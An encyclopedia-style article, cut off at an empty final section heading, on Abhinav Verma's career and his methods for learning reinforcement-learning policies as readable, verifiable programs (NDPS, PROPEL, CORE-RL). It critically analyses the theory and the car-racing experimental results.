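# Abhinav Verma: career and research on programmatic and verifiable reinforcement learning

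## Career record and stated aims

Abhinav Verma is a computer scientist at Pennsylvania State University. He works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, and tries to build agents whose behaviour people can understand and computers can check.

A car learning to drive round a track illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the car's computer (the agent) reads its sensors, which measure things like the car's position and engine speed, and picks an action, such as steering a few degrees to the left. From time to time it receives a reward, a number that is higher when the car advances along the track and lower when it runs off. The rule that turns sensor readings into actions is called the policy. The agent tries different actions, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards those that have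 brought more reward, without being told which policy is right. In his doctoral dissertation, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Verma uses a common definition of the best policy, as the one with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that raises the reward, called the gradient. Networks learn well this way, but an engineer can't tell from the weights why a car controlled by the network brakes where it does.

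The engineer also cannot easily prove anything about the policy. Formal verification means proving by computer that a system has some property in every case the assumptions cover. A test drive shows that the car stayed on the road once, while a proof could show that the policy never steers further left when the car is already at the left edge, whatever the other sensors read. Verma's answer to both difficulties is to have the computer write the policy as a short program in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. The DSL fixes which programs the learner may produce.

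### From pure mathematics to Penn State

Verma came to computer science from pure mathematics. He earned a bachelor's degree in the subject at the University of Delhi and a master's at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where he held a Junior Research Fellowship from India's Council of Scientific & Industrial Research. He then earned a second master's in mathematics at the University of Oregon before working in Champaign, Illinois, at Wolfram Research, the company that makes Mathematica. Verma lists these steps, without dates, in the short biography at the end of his dissertation.

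Verma's doctorate spanned two universities. His adviser was Swarat Chaudhuri, who works on program synthesis (the automatic search for a program that meets a given goal) and its links with machine learning. Chaudhuri (2023), in *Curriculum vitae*, lists Verma as a student at Rice University in Houston from 2016 to 2020 and at the University of Texas at Austin from autumn 2020 to summer 2021. Chaudhuri himself left Rice in December 2019 and started at Austin the next month. The degree is therefore from UT Austin, but the 2018 and 2019 papers, which supply most of the dissertation's algorithms and experiments, date from Verma's time at Rice. Verma mentions only Austin in the dissertation's biography.

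Verma did two internships during these years. He spent the summer of 2019 at SRI International, a research institute in California. According to SRI's *Abhinav Verma*, Anirban Roy and Susmit Jha advised him there on neurosymbolic reinforcement learning, which combines neural networks with programs or logic. The other internship was at Microsoft Research. In his dissertation, Verma thanks Jha, Marc Brockschmidt and Christoph Wintersteiger as internship mentors and describes the internship topics as adjacent to his doctoral research.

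He also won bronze medals in the student research competitions of two programming-language conferences. In 2020 he received a J.P. Morgan AI Research PhD Fellowship, which supported his final year. JPMorgan's profile, *Abhinav Verma*, still lists him at Rice. It mentions his research and a graduate-student outreach programme he led for school pupils from underrepresented groups.

UT Austin approved the dissertation in August 2021. Chaudhuri supervised it, and the other committee members were Rajeev Alur, Joydeep Biswas and Peter Stone. Alur, a specialist in formal methods, had been Chaudhuri's doctoral adviser at the University of Pennsylvania. Biswas and Stone work on robots and learning, and Verma cites both in the dissertation.

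Verma then held a postdoctoral post in Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (IST Austria). It lasted about a year at most, since it fell between his dissertation and his move to Penn State. Chaudhuri omits the post and lists Penn State as Verma's first employment, from autumn 2022. Penn State's *28 new faculty members join the College of Engineering* lists him among the tenure-line faculty who arrived "in summer or early fall 2022". He taught a course on neurosymbolic learning that autumn and one on machine learning and algorithmic AI in spring 2023.

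Verma is an assistant professor. Both he and Chaudhuri give his full title as Hartz Family Career Development Assistant Professor. Penn State's undated department staff list, *CSE Faculty*, gives only "Assistant Professor", though it includes a colleague's career-development title in full. The named post may have expired, but the omission is weak evidence of that because the university's 2022 announcement also left out the Hartz name.

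Verma now trains students of his own, including Tanmay Ambadkar, a fourth-year doctoral candidate in February 2026. In an AIhub interview, *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026), Ambadkar said that Verma introduced him to the problems that keep reinforcement learning out of real-world use, and that this led him towards trustworthy AI. Verma was also the outside member of the committee for Qiu's Rutgers thesis on program synthesis for reinforcement learning, *From Reasoning to Acting* (2025).

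### Who worked on what

PIRL, a framework for learning policies as readable programs, set the direction of Verma's doctorate. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presented the framework at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Vijayaraghavan Murali was then a researcher in Chaudhuri's group. Rishabh Singh and Pushmeet Kohli were also co-authors.

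In 2019 Verma worked with Yisong Yue of the California Institute of Technology on two more methods. Hoang Le joined them and Chaudhuri on PROPEL, which lets a network and a program improve each other in turn. Richard Cheng led the work on CORE-RL, which blends a learned policy with a conventional controller, and Joel Burdick and Gabor Orosz also contributed. The following year Greg Anderson, a doctoral student of Chaudhuri and Isil Dillig at UT Austin, was first author of *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), written with Verma and both supervisors. Its method, Revel, is meant to keep an agent provably safe while it learns.

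Many of these people appear again as co-authors on *Verma, Abhinav*, a page in ML Anthology, an online index of machine-learning papers. The page has 13 entries from 2018 to 2026. Verma wrote a 2023 paper with Yue and Cameron Voloshin about tasks that users state in temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time. Another 2023 paper, on formal guarantees for controllers, reflects Verma's year in Austria and was written with Henzinger, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić. Ambadkar is first author of both 2026 papers, one with Žikelić and the other with Anderson. A few papers are on other subjects, such as a 2025 paper with Xinjie Li on retrosynthesis, the chemistry problem of working backwards from a molecule to ingredients that could make it.

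### The case for programs over networks

Verma explains the aims of his research in *Research Statement*, an undated five-page document. It probably comes from near the end of his doctorate, because he mentions already having the J.P. Morgan fellowship and calls the robotics centre at UT Austin "recently opened". Much of it also appears, almost word for word, in the first chapter of his dissertation.

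Verma argues that neural networks are hard to interpret, hard to verify, unreliable from one training run to the next, and uninformed by what people already know about the task. Verma thinks a well-designed domain-specific language (DSL) can deal with all four problems.

Interpretation matters because people can't audit a network, and struggle to debug it, if they can't follow how it reaches its decisions. A DSL can use terms that people understand. Verma's example is a program for a racing car's accelerator, which his method found automatically. If the track-position sensor reads within 0.011 of zero, the program applies one controller; otherwise it applies a second controller that differs in a single number, 0.39 in place of 0.45. Verma explains that the program accelerates when the car is in line with the track and otherwise slows down. Both are PID controllers, which use a standard engineering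 formula based on the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. *Verifiable and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning through Program Synthesis* (2019), a paper for a doctoral consortium, presents a program of the same form alongside a network for a similar policy, with three hidden layers of 600 units each. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 720,000 weights between the hidden layers alone.

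The striking contrast depends on the program being short. A policy with a hundred nested conditions would also be a program, but hardly anyone could follow it. The program here is short because the language has building blocks large enough to express a good policy in a few lines. The reader still has to know what a PID controller does.

Short programs are also easier to verify. Automated reasoning tools often fail on neural networks because the networks are too large and have no higher-level structure for the tools to use. The accelerator program has two branches, and a tool can analyze both, which makes it much easier to prove things about the policy. Proving something about the car also requires assumptions about how the car and the road respond to each action, which the program doesn't supply.

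Verma uses "unreliability" to mean that training can give different results from one run to the next. Training starts from random weights, which can decide whether the learner finds a useful policy at all, so the same code on the same track may produce a good driver one day and a bad one the next. The building blocks of a DSL act as a regularizer, a constraint that holds the learner back from erratic solutions. In the consortium paper, Verma names only two problems, interpretability and verifiability. JPMorgan's 2020 profile adds the aim of reducing the learner's variance, and the dissertation lists all four aims a year later. Between the consortium paper and the profile came two 2019 projects with Yue, one of which has "Reduced Variance" in its title. Their results seem to have widened the programme, and the four-part scheme would then be partly an interpretation of work already done.

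A network that starts from random weights doesn't benefit from what engineers already know about controlling machines. The designer of a domain-specific language can build that knowledge in, for instance by including PID controllers as ready-made parts. Verma considers the alternative of first training the network on related tasks, but objects that this takes a great deal of computing and comes with few theoretical guarantees.

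Verma argues that a restricted language addresses all four problems at once, while the separate remedies don't combine into a full solution. Tools that explain a network leave it as hard to verify as before, and tools that verify networks work less well as the networks grow. The usual regularizers can stabilize training, but they often introduce biases that are themselves hard to interpret or verify.

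The claim that all the benefits come from the language is the most persuasive part of the case, but also the most vulnerable, because the benefits then depend on someone having designed a good language. If no one knows the right building blocks, there is little to put into the language, and if it can't express a good policy, no search will find one. Verma acknowledges this, naming the creation of such building blocks as one of two things the field needs, along with better algorithms. He writes of "significant room for research" in the design of domain-specific languages (DSLs).

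Verma also wants to keep using neural networks. Programs are hard to learn directly because there are vast numbers of them and a small change to the text can change the behaviour abruptly, so there is no gradient to follow. He therefore trains a network first, then uses an algorithm to distil the result into a program. He ends the statement by claiming that his published work achieves this "without sacrificing performance", which can only be judged by the experiments.

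### Trust, regulation and the uses he has in mind

Verma writes that these drawbacks matter because society has to be able to trust learned software before it can put it to serious use. In some real deployments, he writes, "bad outcomes have led to death and disability", though he names no cases. He argues that such failures make the public and regulators wary, which holds back AI in general.

Verma argues that regulators increasingly ask how automated systems reach their decisions. His examples are the "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, and the accountability for a "plan of treatment" in American medical liability legislation. He had argued more narrowly in the consortium paper that deep reinforcement learning had discovered new adaptive drug therapies for some diseases, but that regulators were unlikely to approve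 them while the policy remained a black box. He proposed there to turn the existing neural policies into readable ones.

When he wrote his research statement, Verma was working with sepsis researchers on treatment rules that adapt to a patient's condition and response. He notes that a system faces fewer regulatory requirements if it only makes recommendations to the attending physician. He was also working with JPMorgan's AI researchers on models for financial markets that would comply with regulations. It isn't obvious that a readable program would satisfy the laws he mentions. A set of controller constants may be clear to an engineer without telling a patient the reason for a treatment, and Verma doesn't say how to turn a program that engineers can read into an explanation that patients can use.

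According to the statement, Verma was also building a collision-avoidance system on an F-16 simulator from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and had begun to run neurosymbolic controllers on F1Tenth, a small racing car. Early results on the car suggested to him that the control parts of the DSL reduced the performance loss that usually occurs when moving from simulation to hardware. He was working with biologists on models that find the points where cells cut and rejoin RNA. His larger aim was to make neurosymbolic learning as easy to pick up as ordinary deep learning. He credited software libraries such as Torch and Theano with much of deep learning's rise and wanted comparable tools for his own field.

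His machine-learning publications barely reflect the medical and financial plans. None of his 13 titles in ML Anthology concerns sepsis or markets, although a machine-learning index would miss a paper in a medical journal. Most of the listed papers from 2023 onward concern safety or logical task descriptions.

The student, Ambadkar, told AIhub that he hopes to extend his own work to large language models and to better methods of aligning them with what people want. Verma does not discuss existential risk or more advanced forms of AI in his known public record, which consists of technical work and the statements described here.

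## Methods for learning policies as programs

Verma's case for programs depends on a computer being able to find good ones. In 2018, Verma and colleagues defined this task precisely as the central problem of the PIRL framework. The user supplies an environment, usually a simulator, in which the agent can act and collect rewards, and a sketch, which is a grammar that limits which programs the learner may produce. The learner has to find the program e allowed by the sketch that has the highest R(e), the expected discounted sum of rewards when e controls the agent.

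In the sketch for the racing car, a program is either a single PID formula or has the form "if B then E₁ else E₂", where E₁ and E₂ are again programs of either kind. The condition B checks whether a weighted sum of the latest sensor readings is above zero, and the learner may join several such checks with "and" or "or". The sketch leaves open the number of branches, the sensors used and the constants, so an engineer can ask for PID control without knowing the right settings. In the experiments, the researchers allowed up to five nested "if" statements, and when two programs had lap times within a second of each other, they kept the one with fewer "if" statements.

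Gradient descent can't search this space directly, because a program can't change gradually from "and" to "or", or from one sensor to another. Even a small change to a number can make the program's output jump, because the program switches branches when a threshold moves past the current reading. Making small edits and keeping those that raise the reward doesn't work well either, because the reward depends on a long series of actions and one edit can put the car into a wall at the first bend.

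### A program for the accelerator

In his dissertation, Verma prints an accelerator program that his search algorithm found. It uses only two of the car's 29 sensors, track position (zero on the centre line) and engine speed. Let P be the latest engine-speed reading, I the sum of recent readings, and D the previous reading minus the latest one. The program's output is then:

- 1.96 + 4.92 × (0.44 − P) + 0.89 × I + 49.79 × D, if the track position is within 0.001 of zero;
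- 1.78 + 4.92 × (0.40 − P) + 0.89 × I + 49.79 × D, otherwise.

The term with P raises the output when the engine is below a target speed of 0.44 in one branch and 0.40 in the other. The term with D lowers the output when the engine is speeding up. The program adds up the readings themselves, whereas a textbook PID controller adds up past errors.

For the same engine readings, the I and D terms are identical in both branches, and P cancels when one formula is subtracted from the other. The difference is (1.96 − 1.78) + 4.92 × (0.44 − 0.40) = 0.18 + 0.1968, or about 0.377. For any given engine readings, the program therefore outputs more acceleration when the car is centred than when it is not.

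When the car is off-centre, the program uses its second branch, which gives a lower output than the first. This need not slow the car, so Verma's description of such a program as slowing the car down when it is off-centre is imprecise. The simulator also clips outputs outside its permitted range, so if both formulas exceed the maximum, the car accelerates equally under either. The centred band is very narrow, so the second formula probably controls the car most of the time. The constants also vary between versions, and in a program of the same shape in the 2018 paper, the gap between the branches is only about 0.16.

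### Neurally Directed Program Search

The Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) algorithm found these programs. Because the reward is irregular, NDPS gives the search an easier target, which is to imitate a neural network that can already drive.

1. Train a network to drive by ordinary deep reinforcement learning. This network is the neural oracle.
2. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and the network's action at each moment.
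3. Generate short program templates that fit the sketch, with blanks for the constants. Fill the blanks so that each program's outputs are close to the recorded actions, try the best candidates in the simulator, and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Let this program drive a lap. For every situation it meets, compute the action the network would have taken, and add the pair to the records.
5. Generate templates with a similar structure to the current program, fit their constants, and switch to the program closest to the network on all the records. If the reward has gone up, return to step 4. Otherwise stop, and return the previous program.

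The algorithm measures closeness by adding up the differences between the program's actions and the network's. If the network's outputs in two situations are 0.5 and 0.6 and the program's are 0.4 and 0.9, the distance is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. This distance is much easier to optimize than the lap's total reward because each difference shows how far off the program was at that moment.

Bayesian optimization chooses the constants. It uses the trials so far to build a statistical estimate of how the error depends on the constants, then tries values where the estimated error is low or uncertain. It needs no gradient, so it works even when the program's output jumps between branches.

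Step 4 deals with a common problem in imitation. A good network never steers into a wall, so its own laps contain no examples of what to do when the car is heading for one. A half-finished program will get into that position, where it most needs guidance. Verma and colleagues adapted this step from DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm. Unlike DAgger, NDPS uses imitation only to guide its search and uses the reward to decide when to stop.

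NDPS depends on a good oracle, so, as Verma acknowledges in his research statement, it finds good programs only where deep reinforcement learning can already find good networks. The best policy for a large network may also have no close equivalent in a small language, and the program that imitates it most closely is not necessarily the one that drives best.

### PROPEL

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, an algorithm that removed the need for a fully trained network. PROPEL can start from a program, even a poor one, and improve it in rounds.

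Each round consists of an update and a projection. In the update, the algorithm adds a network's output to the program's, giving a mixed policy h(s) = π(s) + f(s), where s is the state of the car and its surroundings, π is the program and f is the network's correction. It holds the program fixed and trains the network by gradient descent until the mixed policy performs better. In the projection, the algorithm searches for a program that imitates the mixed policy, much as NDPS imitates its oracle. The new program then goes into the next round. For example, if the program outputs 0.2 on a straight and the network learns a correction of 0.3, the algorithm searches for a program that outputs about 0.5 on straights and also matches the mixed policy elsewhere.

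NDPS amounts to a single projection from a fixed network. In PROPEL, the network only has to learn to improve on a working program, which is easier than learning to drive from scratch. The researchers also tried projecting onto regression trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. These trees are easier to fit than PID programs, but Verma considers them less readable and harder to verify.

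PROPEL can in principle start from a random program or a trained network, but its results still depend on the starting point. When the researchers started it from networks trained with DDPG, the deep-learning algorithm they used throughout, it failed on several tracks where DDPG had also failed. It could often finish those tracks when it started from a very simple hand-written controller. PROPEL therefore needs a crude working program instead of a good network, and for driving a car, such a program is much easier to get.

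The researchers analysed PROPEL as a form of mirror descent, an established optimization method. PROPEL repeats two steps. It first uses the network to find the direction in which cost falls fastest and moves that way through the space of mixed policies, even if the result is no longer a program. It then uses imitation to return to the nearest program. Mirror descent is more general, because the user can choose how to measure which program is nearest. With ordinary squared distance, the researchers' main choice, it reduces to these two steps.

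### What the theory guarantees

Verma and colleagues proved a bound on how far PROPEL's programs fall short of the best program in the language:

E[(1/T) Σ J(π_t)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

J is a policy's expected discounted cost, so lower is better. The programs π₁ to π_T come from T rounds of the algorithm, and π* is the best program the language allows. The left side is the expected regret, which is how far the programs' average cost exceeds that of π*. On the right, σ² is a limit on the variance of the gradient estimates (how widely they scatter), and β is a limit on their bias (how far off they are on average). The projection error, ε, limits the distance between the program that imitation finds and the program nearest to the mixture. The O means the bound holds up to a constant factor.

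As the number of rounds T grows, 1/T shrinks towards zero but ε stays fixed, so the bound levels off at σ√ε + β. With σ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0.04, and ignoring the constant factor, the bound is 0.28 after 25 rounds, 0.22 after 100, and just above its limit of 0.2 after 10,000. Lowering that limit requires a better program search.

The full bound, in the paper's appendix, contains a term proportional to ε/η, where η is the learning rate, or the size of each gradient step. When the steps are very small, the errors made in returning to the set of programs outweigh the progress, but larger steps increase the effect of noise in the gradient. Even the best step size therefore leaves a floor on the error proportional to √ε.

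The bound compares PROPEL's programs only with the best program in the same language, so it doesn't show that they perform nearly as well as a good network. It also applies to the average over all rounds, whereas PROPEL returns the program from the last round.

In his research statement, Verma writes that these guarantees hold "with the minimal assumption that the projection error is bounded", but the proof also assumes that the gradient estimates have limited bias and variance, and that there are limits on how far apart two programs can be and how fast the cost can change from one policy to another. The set of programs must also be convex, which the researchers say one can arrange by allowing random choices among programs.

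The most demanding assumption is that the cost is convex over the enlarged space of programs mixed with networks, meaning that a blend of two policies never has a higher cost than the corresponding average of their costs. A driving task could violate this assumption. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, both may do well, but averaging their steering would send the car into the obstacle.

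Verma is more careful in the dissertation's theory chapter, where he concedes that the assumption may be impossible to verify for a given task and that one can construct examples where the guarantees fail without it. He believes it is usually true for reasonably expressive languages and common cost functions, but he doesn't argue for this, and the obstacle example makes it doubtful for driving. He also suggests using the theory to guide design decisions even where its assumptions may not hold. That seems the right use for it, and experiments then have to show whether PROPEL works on a real task.

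### CORE-RL and noisy learning

A second theorem about PROPEL shows how the result depends on the number of practice runs. Verma and colleagues note that the gradient noise in this theorem can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the length of the task. This noise is also a major reason training is so unreliable from one run to the next.

Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning*, tackled the noise by blending the network with a conventional controller throughout training. In the dissertation's notation, their method, CORE-RL, uses the action

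h = f/(1 + λ) + λπ/(1 + λ)

where f is the network's action, π is the controller's, and λ sets how much weight the controller gets. If f = 0.8, π = 0.2 and λ = 3, then h = 0.8/4 + 3 × 0.2/4 = 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. The result lies much closer to the controller's action, which has three quarters of the weight.

If noise in training shifts the network's action by 0.4, the blended action shifts by only 0.1. Variance depends on the square of such shifts, so it falls to (1/(1 + λ))² of its former value, here one sixteenth. But the policy also becomes biased towards the controller. If the network's action can't exceed 1, the blended action can't exceed 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 in this situation, even if full throttle would be best. The method works well when the controller is fairly close to the best policy, or when λ is small enough for the network to correct the controller's errors.

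Cheng and colleagues also let λ change during driving. When the network's estimate of future reward turns out badly wrong, the algorithm raises λ and relies more on the controller. When the estimate is accurate, λ falls towards zero and the network takes over.

They tested CORE-RL on three tasks, with five or six training runs for each setting. One was CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers designed the controller for this task from a deliberately inaccurate model, with errors of about 60% in the masses and lengths. Another task used recordings of five cars following one another along eight miles of public road. The agent had to control the fourth car to save fuel and avoid collisions.

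CORE-RL did better than DDPG alone on both tasks. The best fixed values of λ were about 4 for CartPole and 5 for car-following. Smaller values made the results erratic and poor, while larger ones made them steady but limited how much the network could improve. In the TORCS racing simulator, the changing λ did best, outperforming both the original controller and DDPG, and its results varied much less than DDPG's.

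Blending the controller with the network seems to matter throughout training. On CartPole, a network that first learned to copy the controller and then trained alone still had high variance and earned lower rewards. Cheng and colleagues also proved that the blended policy keeps some of the controller's stability. If the controller is robust, and both the network's departure from it and the errors in the model are limited, the system settles into a region around its target and stays there. A larger λ makes the region smaller, as they also saw in the CartPole simulations.

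The CORE-RL paper names the need for a reasonable controller as the method's main limitation, and leaves open how bad the controller can be before it stops helping. The final policy also contains a neural network, so it lacks the readability that motivated PIRL. PROPEL uses the same kind of blending to stabilize its gradient steps, but then projects the result back to a program. Revel, the 2020 method for safe exploration, builds on PROPEL's loop.

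### Later work on learning programs

Verma also helped to extend program learning from control to labelling data. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced NEAR, a method tested on recordings of mice, fruit flies and basketball players. NEAR builds a program from the top down, filling the unfinished parts at each stage with neural networks and training them. A network can imitate almost any code that might go there, so the remaining error is an optimistic estimate of what the finished program could achieve. NEAR uses these estimates to decide which partial programs to pursue. One resulting program labels two mice as sniffing if they are close together or have similar accelerations. It was 87% accurate, against 89% for a neural network. Accuracy is a weak test here, because a program can score well while missing most of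 the sniffing. On the F1 score, which also penalizes missed cases, NEAR's better search method averaged 0.45, the network 0.48 and a plain search through programs 0.22. However, Shah, Zhan and colleagues found a longer program that scored 0.46 harder to interpret than a short one that scored 0.22.

Later methods have dropped the neural oracle. π-PRL replaces the choice between program structures with continuous weights that gradient descent can adjust. Converting those weights into a single program can reduce performance, so *DiPRL* (2026) adds a penalty during training to limit the loss. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies programs to factory scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible. Its algorithm alters a program at random, fits the constants by Bayesian optimization, and keeps whichever version produces the best schedules. It beat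 standard scheduling rules and deep reinforcement learning even with only 100 training episodes. The small language probably helps, since each program only chooses among five existing rules, such as "shortest processing time first", using five measures of the factory's state. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026), an AI coding agent proposes the program sketch, which PIRL's users had to write themselves, and a symbolic search fills in the details. Across 14 games, the search alone beat the coding agent alone, and the two together did best.

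## What the car-racing experiments found

Verma's claim that his methods produce readable programs without losing performance rests mostly on experiments from 2018 and 2019, which he collected in his 2021 dissertation. The experiments use TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), a game that AI researchers have often used as a test bed. The full game has up to 89 sensors and five controls, and drivers must also plan pit stops. Verma used the simpler practice mode, which leaves out race strategy, and his agents read 29 sensors and controlled only steering and acceleration.

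A lap time comes too rarely to guide training, so the agent receives a reward at every moment instead:

r = V cos θ − V sin θ − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. If the car points straight along the track, the reward is V(1 − |d|). At a speed of 100, the car earns 100 on the centre line and 80 at d = 0.2. Every term grows with speed, so a car that keeps straight and near the middle always earns more by going faster.

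The neural baseline is DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), which trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, and adjusts the first to favor actions for which the second predicts high reward. DDPG can output any steering angle within a range, whereas some other methods must choose from a short list. Verma and colleagues also tried two popular alternatives, PPO and TRPO, but neither learned to finish the tracks. The results therefore compare programs with DDPG as these researchers ran it, not with neural networks in general.

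### NDPS on two tracks

In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested NDPS, which searches for a program that imitates a trained network, on two tracks. On the easy track, CG-Speedway-1, the program averaged 1:01.56 a lap, 13% slower than the network's 54.27 seconds. On the harder track, Aalborg, it averaged 2:38.87, 45% slower than the network's 1:49.66.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the sketch, which limits the programs the search may consider, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a race on either track. The search also failed on both tracks when it used only the network's own laps, without recording what the network would do in the situations the program got into. Without any network to imitate, the search found a program that lapped the speedway in 2:07.09, but none for Aalborg.

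The "if" statements mattered much less. Programs without them, which use a single PID formula for each control, lapped the speedway in 1:01.60, only 0.04 seconds slower than the full method. On Aalborg they were about six seconds slower. The researchers' rule was to prefer the simpler of two nearly equal programs, so the single formula should have been chosen for the speedway, but the accelerator program they printed for that track has two branches. Most of the performance there seems to come from the PID formula that they had built into the language.

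The programs steered more smoothly than the network. On the speedway, the standard deviation of the steering, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. On Aalborg, it was 0.25 for the program and 0.90 for the network. The maximum possible is 1, so the network must have spent much of the Aalborg race swinging between nearly full left and nearly full right.

The programs also drove farther than the networks when sensors failed. The researchers randomly blocked the engine-speed and track-position sensors, which they chose because the programs depend on them. With a 50% chance of blocking, the program drove 1,976 metres on the speedway before crashing, and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the program drove 1,477 metres and the network 71. With a 90% chance, the program drove 200 metres on the speedway and 287 on Aalborg, and the network drove at most 20 on either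 track. Both drivers crashed in these tests, and even 1,477 metres is little more than half a lap of Aalborg.

In three simpler control games, programs again scored below networks. The networks passed both MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and CartPole, a pole-balancing task. The best version of NDPS just reached the standard pass mark in MountainCar but scored 183 in CartPole, where the pass mark is 195.

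### PROPEL and its starting controller

Verma and colleagues tested PROPEL, in which a network and a program improve each other in turn, on five tracks with 25 training runs per track. They took the best lap from each run, counted a crash as an infinitely long lap, and reported the median. They compared PROPEL, including the version that produces trees, with VIPER, a 2018 method by Osbert Bastani and colleagues that copies a trained network into a decision tree. The table gives median lap times in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. "Crash" means more than half of the runs crashed.

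| Method | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0%) | 322.59 (0%) | 244.19 (0%) | 340.29 (0%) | 402.89 (0%) |
| DDPG | 78.82 (24%) | 89.71 (28%) | 101.06 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
| NDPS | 108.25 (24%) | 126.80 (28%) | 163.25 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
| VIPER | 83.60 (24%) | 87.53 (28%) | 110.57 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
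| PROPEL, programs | 93.67 (4%) | 119.17 (4%) | 147.28 (12%) | 124.58 (16%) | 256.59 (16%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.33 (4%) | 79.39 (4%) | 109.83 (16%) | 118.80 (24%) | 236.01 (36%) |

NDPS and VIPER crash exactly as often as DDPG because they imitate DDPG networks. PROPEL's programs are far more reliable and usually finish even the two tracks on which DDPG usually crashes. On the other three tracks they are 19%, 33% and 46% slower than DDPG, and the real gap is larger because DDPG's median times count the networks that crashed. On Aalborg, for example, 15 of the 25 networks finished, so the median is the time of the third-slowest finisher, and most of the finishers were faster than that.

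The trees come closer to supporting Verma's claim. They are faster than DDPG's median on G-Track and E-Road and 9% slower on Aalborg. The experiments therefore support using readable programs for reliability and less readable trees for speed, but they don't show a readable program that is as fast as a good network.

PROPEL also had an advantage over DDPG because it started from a hand-written PID controller, which was very slow but never crashed, while DDPG started from random weights. Verma reports that when PROPEL started from DDPG networks instead, its programs crashed in 68% of runs on Ruudskogen and 92% on Alpine-2, the same rates as DDPG alone. On Aalborg they crashed in 48% of runs, slightly more often than DDPG. On the easier tracks, PROPEL reduced DDPG's crash rate from 24% to 12% on G-Track and from 28% to 8% on E-Road. When starting from a network worked, it could also produce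 faster programs, with a median time of 108 seconds on E-Road compared with 119 from the hand-written controller.

On the hardest tracks, the reliability seems to come more from the controller than from writing the policy as a program. CORE-RL's success in TORCS supports this, because that method also used a controller but didn't produce a program. A fairer test of programs would give the same controller to the methods they are compared with.

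### Driving on unseen tracks

Verma and his co-authors also argued that programs cope better than neural networks with tracks they haven't trained on. In 2018, they tried each NDPS program on two new tracks. The programs finished all four races and the networks crashed in all four, although on Ruudskogen the network had driven 3,232 metres of a 3,274-metre lap.

With five tracks, there are 20 ways to train on one and test on another. PROPEL's programs usually finished the test track in 10 of these pairs, its trees in 5 and DDPG in 2. But 8 of the 20 pairs involve training on Ruudskogen or Alpine-2, where most DDPG networks never learned to finish the training track, so their failure on other tracks is weak evidence about transfer. Without those pairs, the programs usually finished in 5 of 12 and DDPG in 2. Verma writes that PROPEL's generalization "still leaves much room for improvement".

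The lap times suggest that PROPEL's programs transferred better to unfamiliar tracks because they drove more slowly. After training on Aalborg, the DDPG networks lapped G-Track in 91 seconds, while the PROPEL programs took 201. A slower car is more likely to get round an unfamiliar bend. PROPEL's trees are faster than its programs, and they transferred less well.

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), including Levi Lelis of the University of Alberta, tested this explanation in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. To encourage more cautious driving, they halved the V cos θ term in the reward used to train DDPG. A car heading straight along the track then earns V(0.5 − |d|). This halves the reward for speed on the centre line, and once |d| passes 0.5, going faster lowers the reward.

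The cautious networks were slower on the speedway, at 1:17 a lap, but most could also drive tracks they hadn't trained on. Of the 13 networks that learned the speedway, ten could finish CG track 2 and nine could finish E-Road, the two new tracks from the 2018 test. All four networks that learned Aalborg finished both Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. These four were also faster than the NDPS program, averaging 2:24 on Aalborg and 2:46 on Ruudskogen, compared with the program's 2:38 and 3:19.

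Training was still unreliable, with only 13 of 30 networks learning the speedway and 4 of 15 learning Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues also took their figures for the original reward from the 2018 paper instead of retraining with their own code, so other differences in training may explain part of the improvement. Even so, a network that is faster than the program and also transfers is hard to reconcile with the idea that programs transfer better because they are programs.

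Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL would lose their advantage if they got better at minimizing lap times on the training track. The older results support this a little. The NDPS program trained on Aalborg finished Alpine-2, but most of PROPEL's somewhat faster Aalborg programs crashed there.

The paper criticizes the tests and proposes tasks where a program's structure should matter more. One is a maze with few walls, in which the agent has to remember where it has been. A search guided by a language model produced breadth-first search, a standard path-finding algorithm that works on mazes of any size. A neural network with memory failed even on the small training mazes. The comparison may have been unfair, because the breadth-first search program read the position of every wall directly from the simulator.

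### Proofs about the programs

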